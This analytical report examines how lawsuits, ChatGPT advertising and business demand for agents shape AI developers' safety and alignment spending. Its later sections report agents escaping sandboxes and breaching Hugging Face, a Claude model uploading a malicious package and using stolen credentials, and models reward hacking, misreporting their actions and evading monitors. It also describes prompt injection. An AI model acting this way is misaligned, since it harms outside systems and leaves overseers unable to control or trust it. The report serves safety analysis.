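- Models that engineers trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out.
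- Advisers warned that sexual chats could create unhealthy emotional attachments.
- Some employees doubted that the product fit OpenAI's mission.
- Some investors thought the "relatively small upside" didn't justify the risk to the company's reputation.

The last reason has the clearest link to revenue. Investors could tolerate giving up adult content because it was unlikely to earn much, and a scandal might have put off business customers, who supplied a growing share of OpenAI's income. If adult content had been expected to bring in a quarter of the company's revenue, the advisers' warnings might not have been enough to stop it. The feature still had no release date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI has not ruled it out, but told the Financial Times that it would first do long-term research on sexual chats and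 emotional attachment.

### What it has cost

Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI has published a budget for this work, and Character.AI's settlement terms are secret. The public record consists mostly of headcounts, such as the 170 clinicians drawn from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. If each of the 170 had worked 40 hours at $300 an hour (both figures are invented), the bill would have been about $2 million. Engineers, computing time and the reasoning models that answer distressed users probably cost much more.

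The legal claims are far larger. Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion, based on the number of children in the state who use or could use ChatGPT. About 1.25% of Americans live in Oregon, so if every state claimed the same amount per resident, the total would be roughly $160 billion, more than three times OpenAI's annualized revenue. Courts rarely award everything a plaintiff asks for, but the same consumer-protection approach won $942 million from Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

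Even an unlikely loss can justify spending on trust and safety. A 5% chance of paying Oregon's minimum claim would cost OpenAI about $100 million on average. A $30 million program that halved that chance would save the company about $50 million on average in this case alone, and more across all the other lawsuits, before counting any benefit to users.

Lawsuits can also discourage useful safety work. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI argued in the Raine case that Adam's use of ChatGPT was "unforeseeable". That argument will be harder to make in later cases because the company has published an estimate implying that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to measure such signs, or at least not to publish the results. States also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety, and a company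 can reduce the risk of such accusations either by improving its product or by promising less. A legal duty to measure these harms and publish the results would remove the advantage of staying silent.

### Did the work go beyond trust and safety?

Most of what developers spent in response to harms to children and vulnerable users went to trust and safety measures such as parental controls, age estimation, crisis hotlines and alerts. These measures would not stop a terrorist or an AI system that had escaped human control.

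Changes to the model's training are the main exception. OpenAI trained GPT-5 not to affirm delusional beliefs and to stay reliable in long conversations, where earlier safeguards had weakened. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. A model that keeps following its developer's rules after hundreds of messages urging it to break them is useful to a suicidal teenager's parents, to a business that runs agents for days, and to alignment researchers. But the tests checked what the model said to people in distress, not whether it had hidden goals or behaved well only when it thought it was being watched, so the overlap with catastrophic-risk research is limited.

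OpenAI has not said whether it hired people for this work or moved them from other safety teams, so some of them may have come from alignment research.

Some of the states that sued in October 2026 made a much broader demand, asking courts to restrict OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Courts may well refuse, because the demand has little connection to the harms the states describe and judges would struggle to decide what counts as proof of alignment. If a court did agree, OpenAI would have to either fund enough alignment research to satisfy the judge or give up the models.

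## What does advertising change?

Advertisers put pressure on developers whenever they decide where to spend next month's budget, while families and state governments do so only from time to time. That pressure could weaken or strengthen safety efforts. A developer that sells advertising gains when people use its product longer, tell it more about themselves and buy what its advertisers sell. But companies don't want their names next to racist content, so a developer may also spend more on moderation to keep advertisers. OpenAI has sold advertising in ChatGPT only since February 2026, so much of the evidence comes from search engines, social networks and experiments.

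### How an advertisement reaches a ChatGPT user

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about a trip to Santa Fe and may see a labeled advertisement for desert cottages below the answer. Advertisements appear only on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, free users can avoid them by accepting fewer messages and giving up some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, partly by using its age-estimation software. It limits advertisements for people who haven't logged in to those suitable for all audiences.

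OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bars advertisements from conversations about subjects that advertisers avoid, such as hate, weapons and terrorism. It also bars them from conversations in which the user may be vulnerable, such as when they are dealing with grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Software classifies each conversation by its content and context, so an advertisement may still appear after a passing mention of a funeral, and one may be blocked even if a barred subject is presented as fiction.

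OpenAI has already loosened these limits. In January it promised to keep advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped automatically excluding conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Advertisements can now appear with a general question about mortgages, but should not appear when the person asking is about to lose their home. OpenAI also accepts some American advertisers for personal loans, health insurance and legal services.

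Lawyers, insurers and lenders pay some of the highest prices in search advertising, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to relax the rule. The old rule probably also blocked many harmless questions. But the new one depends on software to distinguish curiosity from distress, which may be hard when someone asks how to combine credit-card debts.

When several advertisements are eligible, OpenAI holds an auction that weighs each bid by relevance, and the winner pays a price based on the next-best offer. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, suggests a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI doesn't publish its formula, but a common version works like this:

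| Advertiser | Bid per click | Expected clicks per 1,000 views | Value of the offer per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | $5 | 5 | $25 |
| Cottages | $3 | 12 | $36 |

The cottages win and pay just enough to match the hotel's $25, or about $2.08 per click. OpenAI earns more when it can find several ads that the same user is likely to click, so it gains from knowing more about that user.

If users allow personalization, the system can use their past chats, ChatGPT's saved memories and their reactions to earlier advertisements. If they turn it off, they still see advertisements that match the current conversation.

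OpenAI says advertisers never see these conversations and receive only totals, such as views and clicks. But advertisers can learn a little more when someone clicks, because they can add tracking codes to their links. A shop that aims an advertisement at people planning weddings can tell which visitors came from it. If a visitor then buys something, the shop can connect the interest in weddings to a name and address.

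### From a test to a $3 billion yearly rate

ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue reached $100 million within two months of launch, according to The Daily Upside. On August 31, less than 200 days after the launch, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion. In December, Sarah Friar said it had been $2 billion before the holidays and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Retailers advertise heavily around Cyber Monday, so the $3 billion rate may not hold in January. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ChatGPT ads covered 89 countries, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

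Annualized figures can make a young business look larger than it is. In October, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) repeated a Fortune report that OpenAI was on track for $2.5 billion in booked advertising revenue for the full year. Even on the generous assumption that advertising ran at an annual rate of $1 billion from April to August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December, revenue for 2026 would be only about $1.2 billion. The $2.5 billion may include orders for later campaigns, or it may have been too optimistic.

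AdClarity's outside estimate is closer to OpenAI's own figures. It put total advertising spending in October at $116.6 million, according to Digiday's *How shoppers are adopting AI for product research ahead of Black Friday*. That is an annual rate of $1.4 billion, between the August and pre-holiday rates.

Even $3 billion a year in advertising revenue is only about $2.70 for each of the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying, so OpenAI has good reason to show more advertisements or charge more for them. It also needs the money, because its annualized revenue at the end of November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

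### What other developers do

Google shows ads around the AI-written answers in its search engine. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, said the company had no plans to put ads in the Gemini app. Google can afford to wait because search advertising already pays for much of its AI work.

Since December 2025, Meta has used what people tell Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. It excludes conversations about subjects such as religion, health and political views. This gives Meta a financial interest in what people reveal to the assistant, even if they never see an advertisement there.

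Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, which would put commercial influence much closer to the answer than OpenAI's rules allow. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 but later moved away from advertising because its executives worried that users would start to doubt its answers.

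Anthropic's promise to keep advertisements out of Claude costs it little. Claude's forecast share of US internet users is less than a fifth of ChatGPT's, so at OpenAI's best rate Anthropic might earn about $500 million a year from advertising, less than 1% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. The promise may pay for itself if it reassures business customers. Anthropic's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it needed the money.

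### What advertising rewards

Sergey Brin and Larry Page introduced Google in a 1998 paper, two years before the company began selling advertising. They wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be biased toward advertisers and against users. One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

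Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of advertising. The New Republic summarizes her concern as the risk of copying social media's model, which rewards keeping people engaged. In an essay for The New York Times, Hitzig wrote that she didn't consider advertising immoral, but was worried because people had confided in ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs. She also argued that a growing advertising business would give OpenAI a strong reason to override its own rules, and pointed to Facebook, which abandoned the privacy promises it made in its early years.

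OpenAI says in its principles that it doesn't "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Computing costs may help it keep that promise for now. If a click brings in $3 and one view in a hundred leads to a click, an advertisement earns 3 cents per view on average. A conversation that costs 10 cents in computing, as in the earlier invented example, would need four advertisements to make a profit. A social network can show another post for almost nothing, so it has a stronger reason to keep people scrolling. If computing becomes cheaper and advertisements more expensive, OpenAI's incentives will look more like a social network's.

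OpenAI is also changing how it measures success. In a December memo, Brockman told employees that "our most important business metric will be top-line revenue", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Revenue replaces weekly active users, which should reduce the incentive to attract people who will never bring in money, though with advertising, free users now do. In January the company had promised to put "user trust and user experience over revenue". Brockman also asked employees to resist pressures that get in the way of OpenAI's mission. The January promise and the new metric don't strictly conflict, but an employee whose project would raise revenue and slightly reduce trust may find it harder to know which one applies.

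The most serious concern is that advertisers could influence the chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues studied this with 179 people, who used a chatbot whose answers contained no advertisements, unlabeled product promotions, or labeled ones. Participants had trouble noticing the promotions and rated the answers with unlabeled promotions more highly. When the researchers told participants about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. A developer that judged this design by user ratings alone would have a reason to hide the advertisements. OpenAI's A/B test similarly made the flattering version of GPT-4o look good.

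*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi et al., 2026), a newer and larger study, measured what people chose. It asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot, with a fifth of the books randomly designated as sponsored. About 61% of people whose chatbot tried to persuade them picked a sponsored book, compared with 22% of those who saw sponsored books placed in search results. Choosing at random would give 20%, so the search placements had little effect. Most participants didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, and a "sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's effect. However, people may be more careful when choosing a mortgage than an e-book.

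OpenAI forbids this kind of promotion in ChatGPT's own answers, but something similar may happen after a user clicks an advertisement. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let the user chat with an AI agent representing the advertiser. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that this conversation is labeled and separate from the user's original chat. Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format* reports that the furniture retailer Wayfair is one of the companies trying it. Users know they are talking to an advertiser's agent, but this won't protect them much if labels have as little effect as they did in the e-book experiment.

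Advertising could also affect ChatGPT's answers without any advertiser asking. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of a model, and one tends to steer conversations toward shopping. That version would bring in more advertising revenue, and a team that watched revenue might choose it for everyone. In its principles, OpenAI rules out optimizing for time spent and says answers depend on what is most helpful. It doesn't say whether the people who choose between models can see how much advertising revenue each version earns. A rule that kept those figures from them would be cheap and make OpenAI's promise more convincing.

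### When advertisers leave

The formal comparison of advertising and subscription platforms left out most of the pressure advertisers can apply. YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) show that this pressure can be strong but doesn't always work.

In early 2017 The Times of London reported that advertisements were appearing on extremist videos on YouTube. Large advertisers, including AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson, suspended their spending. Google, which owns YouTube, apologized, gave advertisers more control over placement and stopped running advertisements on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. More companies left that November, after reports of sexual comments on videos of children. In December YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said that in 2018 Google would have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules.

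The boycott did Google little financial harm, since its parent company's revenue kept growing throughout 2017. The fear of losing more advertisers, along with bad publicity and pressure from governments, was apparently enough to make Google spend more. Some of the new spending protected viewers, because reviewers removed more harmful videos. But YouTube also left many videos up and only stopped showing advertisements on them, which solved the advertisers' problem.

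Twitter cut its staff before its advertising revenue fell. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its employees roughly a week later. Many advertisers paused their spending, partly because they worried about moderation. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. More companies, including Apple, Disney and IBM, left that November after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and a campaign group found advertisements next to pro-Nazi material.

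Unlike Google, Musk publicly insulted the departing advertisers, and X later sued some of them. X told Australia's online-safety regulator that it had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% after the takeover, and the engineers working on safety by about 80%. X lost more from its boycott than Google did from its own, but did less to satisfy its advertisers. This is probably because Google's managers had to answer to outside shareholders, while Musk controlled X and was willing to lose the money. Advertisers can make safety cuts expensive, but they can't prevent them if the owner is willing to accept the losses.

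This pressure may be weaker for chatbots. A journalist could find a bank's advertisement on an extremist video and publish a screenshot, but ChatGPT's conversations are private, so only the user is likely to see a misplaced advertisement. Advertisers also have little way to check. AdExchanger reports that most of a group of potential advertisers declined to take part, citing the high cost and the lack of data on chatbot advertising. They also had few assurances about where their advertisements would appear. Some qualifying advertisers can now give OpenAI phrases to avoid, which helps protect their brands but not the users in conversations that no advertiser wants.

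### The safety work that advertising creates

Advertising requires work that a subscription service doesn't need. With more than 100,000 advertisers, OpenAI will attract some frauds, and it has to find them before they reach users who trust ChatGPT.

| Work | What OpenAI does | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser checks | Looks for signs of fraud and asks for licenses in some industries | Users |
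| Advertisement review | Uses AI models to check each advertisement and the page it links to, and sends some cases to staff | Users and honest advertisers |
| Detection of sensitive conversations | Blocks advertisements when a conversation seems unsafe or the user seems vulnerable | Advertisers and vulnerable users |
| Separation from answers | Runs advertisements on separate systems and labels them | Users |
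| Incident response | Investigates reports and can pause an advertisement or suspend an advertiser | Users |

Nearly all of this is trust and safety work. OpenAI passes some of the cost to agencies that place advertisements for other companies, because its advertising terms require them to also check their clients' legal status and licenses.

The scale makes mistakes likely. If 100,000 advertisers each submitted 20 advertisements, OpenAI would have two million to review. If 2% of those broke the rules and the review caught 95% of them, 2,000 bad advertisements would still get through (all figures except the number of advertisers are invented). OpenAI keeps monitoring advertisements after approval because its first review can't catch everything. Even so, a scam that runs for only a few hours could reach many people before anyone reports it.

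Most of these checks prevent harms that advertising itself introduces. If OpenAI hired 500 people to review advertisements, its trust and safety budget would rise, but users might be no safer than before it sold advertisements. A comparison of developers' spending should count this work separately, because Anthropic, for example, doesn't need to spend anything on removing fraudulent advertisements from Claude.

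Detecting sensitive conversations is the main exception, because the same software could help users. If it recognizes grief or emotional dependence, it could also prompt ChatGPT to respond more carefully or suggest talking to a friend. OpenAI already looks for signs of distress for safety reasons, and advertising gives it another reason to pay for better detection. But advertisers only need their ads kept out of these conversations, which is much easier than helping the user. As with YouTube's videos, blocking ads can protect a brand even if the conversation remains dangerous for the user.

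### Can anyone outside verify the separation?

OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems from its chat model and don't affect answers. Assad Awan, an OpenAI executive, described the separation as visual and technical, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*. In March the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), but it didn't publish the metrics. Even if the metrics are accurate, trust is a poor measure of whether answers are independent of ads, since Tang and colleagues found that people often fail to notice promotions.

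Outsiders can check some of the claims by using ChatGPT. SE Ranking, a company that sells advertising-tracking tools, compared advertisements with the prompts they appeared under. It found that 14.35% were no more related to their own prompt than to a random one, Search Engine Journal reports. The share was 2.6% for pets and 54.2% for news and politics. The comparison suggests the matching was often loose, but it can't show whether advertisements appeared in the private conversations that OpenAI promises to protect.

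A better test of the answers would use ChatGPT's ad-free option. Researchers could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with and without advertisements and count how often each brand appeared. If an advertiser's brand appeared in 30% of answers without advertisements and 33% with them, researchers would need about 3,800 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which a university team could afford. They could also check whether ChatGPT mentioned a company more often after it started advertising.

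Neither test would detect a change that affected every account equally. If OpenAI trained one model to steer conversations toward shopping and used it on all plans, accounts with and without advertisements would get similar answers. Detecting this would require access to OpenAI's training objectives and the results it used to choose between models. An independent auditor could examine them, as accountants already examine security controls for SOC 2 reports, but OpenAI's advertising rules don't provide for such an audit.

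American consumer-protection law still gives OpenAI some reason to keep its promise. It forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a false statement that advertisements don't affect answers could lead to penalties. But a regulator would first need grounds to suspect that the statement was false, and the evidence would probably have to come from an employee or from documents that a court forced OpenAI to hand over.

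## Does demand for reliable agents pay for alignment research?

Advertising mostly pays for safety work on problems that advertising creates. Selling agents could do more for alignment research, because businesses that let agents act on their accounts worry about some of the same failures that alignment researchers do. An agent that pays a company's suppliers might release a payment without a manager's required approval, or follow instructions that a fraudster had hidden in an invoice. It might also mark invoices as checked without checking them, or misreport its actions to the finance team.

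Consumers face similar risks. Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026. The New Republic reported that the agent accepted a low offer on a user's Facebook Marketplace listing and gave the buyer the user's home address without telling him.

Alignment researchers see such failures as early cases of loss of control. They also rely on test results and on models' own accounts of their work to judge whether a model is safe. A model that cheats on tests and misreports its actions makes both kinds of evidence unreliable.

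The move from chatbots to agents has already changed Anthropic's alignment training. Most of the alignment training for its Claude 4 models used ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. Anthropic says this had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. When it ran a scaled-down version of the training on a small model, misbehavior in a test of agents fell only slightly and soon leveled off.

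### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they got around both limits. They left messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages, used flaws in that server to reach the internet, and searched for the answers to their test.

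The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answers, which they had found by cheating, but they expected the grader to check their method too. The grader did not check it, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

OpenAI missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how far the activity had gone.

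Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30 and later found a fourth. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulated hacking exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

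The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first largely took this at face value. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex work but less reliable at explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It also sometimes used outside tools or services without asking, even when that could be unsafe.

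| Failure | In a company that pays invoices | In the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding permission | The agent releases a payment without a manager's approval | Agents left their sandboxes and entered other companies' systems |
| Obeying planted instructions | Text in an invoice redirects a payment | An OpenAI agent dropped its objections when another agent posted "GO" |
| Faking success | The agent marks unchecked invoices as checked | OpenAI's agents looked for answers instead of solving tasks |
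| Misreporting work | The ledger lists checks that never took place | GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its actions in some tests |

The break-ins happened in tests where models were asked to hack and ran without the safeguards that customers get, so they are a poor guide to how often a business agent would do the same. But they suggest that the failures customers complain about can have the same causes as those that worry alignment researchers.

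### Whose instructions count

Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, file or message that makes an agent follow an outsider's instructions. OpenAI's main defense is the "instruction hierarchy" that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It ranks a business's standing instructions above a user's requests, and both above any text the agent reads while working. If an invoice contains a sentence telling the agent to change the supplier's bank details, the agent should treat it as part of the document, not as an order. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) reports that training a model on invented conflicts between the levels made it better at following the higher-ranking instruction.

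The same ranking helps a developer enforce its safety rules. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats prompt injection and jailbreaks as versions of one problem, a model letting a lower-ranking instruction override a higher one. A model that ignores the instructions in the fraudster's invoice should therefore also be harder to persuade to break its rules on weapons.

There is some direct evidence that work on making agents reliable overlaps with alignment research. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to handle conflicting instructions, using tasks that a program could grade. The trained model was better at resisting prompt injection and at following safety rules in its system prompt. It got the maximum score on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, which included attempts to make an agent send malicious emails.

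That test uses a fixed set of attacks, though, while real attackers can keep trying new ones. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the boundary brittle, citing evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which companies' models let a user's request override a higher-ranking rule. Newer models may do better. Many tests are also much simpler than real work, because they use short conversations or give the model a ready-made record of tool use. A bank can't use them to learn how often its agent would be fooled during a long job.

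The Hugging Face incident showed that an agent can follow an unauthorized instruction even without an attacker. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board and set a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions, which should also help a company whose agent reads invoices from strangers.

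An instruction hierarchy can't correct a mistake by its highest-ranking source. That source told Anthropic's models they had no internet access when they did. The company now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", so that the sentence still forbids access if someone sets up the test wrongly.

### When cheating spreads

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for good results. Reward hacking happens when the model earns the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests might rewrite the tests. A business that buys this agent could get broken software and a report that all the tests passed.

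Reward hacking matters for safety because models that learn to cheat on one kind of task can misbehave on others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI compared models trained to cheat on coding tasks with similar models that were not. The cheating models were more deceptive, and one of them, a version of o3-mini, also sabotaged oversight more often.

Anthropic tested the idea on a larger scale after the incidents. It trained a model on 80 of its own training environments (practice tasks with a scoring method) that its staff or monitoring systems had found to be open to cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in simulations the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It was also willing to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader.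 The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic sells, did not misbehave as much.

This is the strongest evidence that ordinary product quality and catastrophic risk overlap, though Anthropic deliberately concentrated the flawed tasks and every attack was simulated. Customers complain when models rewrite code tests, and a stronger form of that habit produced a model willing to attack strangers' computers. But customers would have had trouble recognizing that model, because it behaved well in evaluations with no obvious grader.

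Anthropic had already spent a good deal on the problem. In February 2026 it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system that manages them, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Broken tasks also waste computing power and teach the model to work badly, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix them apart from any concern about alignment.

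Commercial pressure also makes the problem worse. Customers who want agents to do longer and harder jobs give a developer a reason to train on more tasks, and each new task is another chance for a model to learn to cheat. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them.

Customers also dislike agents that give up. OpenAI blames part of the July incident on agents that kept trying tasks that seemed impossible, and it now rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. If a company's agent does 1,000 jobs a day and stops unnecessarily in 5% of them, staff have to deal with 50 interruptions. If it exceeds its permissions in 0.1% of them, that happens once a day and may go unnoticed. The company will complain about the interruptions, and a developer that responds to those complaints could end up making the agent more reckless.

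### Monitoring what agents do

Monitoring means checking an agent's actions and sometimes its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI expanded its monitoring system after the Hugging Face incident. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to larger automated systems, which review the agent's actions and reasoning. The system pages the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. If they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

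OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of monitoring models at roughly 20% of the computing power those models use to produce their output. If that computing power cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), monitoring would add $200 million. A developer can pass this cost on to customers when it monitors their agents, but it has to pay from its general budget when it monitors its own experiments.

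Businesses also buy monitoring. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which classifiers block dangerous actions. After the incidents, Anthropic checked whether these classifiers and other monitors would have caught the three cases it had examined in depth.

| Monitor | Result on the three cases |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
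| Classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that block actions in Anthropic's own tests | Caught the behavior reliably |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterward | Missed the Mythos 5 case |

The last monitor failed because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Both companies ran these checks knowing what had gone wrong, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would catch a new kind of failure.

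Still, some safeguards that developers had built for customers but left out of these tests worked well. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. It had left these out to measure what the models could do. Commercial demand had therefore helped pay for protection that could have prevented much of the damage.

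Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. Better behavior can come with weaker monitoring. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far, though its chain of thought may be harder to monitor. A business would probably notice the better behavior but not the weaker monitoring.

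### What the developers moved to safety

Both companies stopped some work and moved staff, but the measures were not all responses to the incidents, and many were not alignment research.

| When in 2026 | Developer | Measure | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training | Alignment and reliability |
| April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers, and some researchers | Mostly security |
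| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to training environments for about a month | Alignment and reliability |
| July–August | Anthropic | Paused outside cybersecurity tests for a time and riskier training environments for several weeks | Security and alignment |
| July–August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and moved staff | Security, safety and alignment |
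| September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and separately paused training of its most capable models until October 1 | Alignment, reliability and security |

The clearest staffing figure either company has given is the 150 engineers Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work in April. The company feared that capable attackers would go after Mythos. It moved the engineers three months before it discovered the incidents, so the move was not a response to them, and most teams had returned to their earlier work by early summer. If each engineer cost $600,000 a year (an invented figure), three months would have cost about $22 million, or 0.2% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. The delay to new product features was probably a larger loss.

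OpenAI has not said how many people it moved, but it says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Competition made the delay more damaging. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its first pause days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, while both were preparing to sell shares. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too.

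Customers' interests probably explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra better than they explain the pauses. OpenAI planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, where users would soon have noticed an agent that misdescribed its work. Saachi Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions and train it to behave better, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The alignment work on GPT-6.1 Astra therefore also helps develop the next product.

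The earlier GPT-6 Astra did reach customers. OpenAI reported that it stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found the opposite in simulated hacking exercises without OpenAI's usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized attack through other companies' software in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes continued after testers told it that anything not on its target list was off limits.

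Both results can be right. OpenAI's tests covered more ordinary work, and the institute warned that the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. But a company that uses agents to process invoices would care much more about the first result than the second.

### How customers reacted

The incidents did not visibly hurt sales, though growth might have been faster without them. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, when it made its July disclosure. OpenAI's share of business spending on OpenRouter rose sharply when it launched GPT-6, less than two months after it admitted its part in the break-in.

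Businesses have instead limited what agents can do. Das and Aryan (2026) report in *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* that companies are restricting the systems agents can reach and deciding when a person must step in. They cite an Infosys and HfS Research survey of 500 large organizations, in which almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The survey came out earlier in the year, so some of the caution probably predates the July break-in.

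Many buyers have had problems with AI agents. In a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers, 31% worldwide and 53% in the UK said an agent had broken company policy in a way that affected the business (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*). Dataiku, which paid for the survey, sells software for managing AI and so benefits when companies worry about agents.

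This caution gives developers a strong reason to make agents more trustworthy. Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year together bring in about $26 billion a year. If better control of agents persuaded them to give Anthropic's agents 10% more work, Anthropic would gain about $2.6 billion a year in revenue, which could pay for a lot of research. A bad release is also expensive. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may discover a model's new abilities only after launch and then have to withdraw or retrain it at significant expense.

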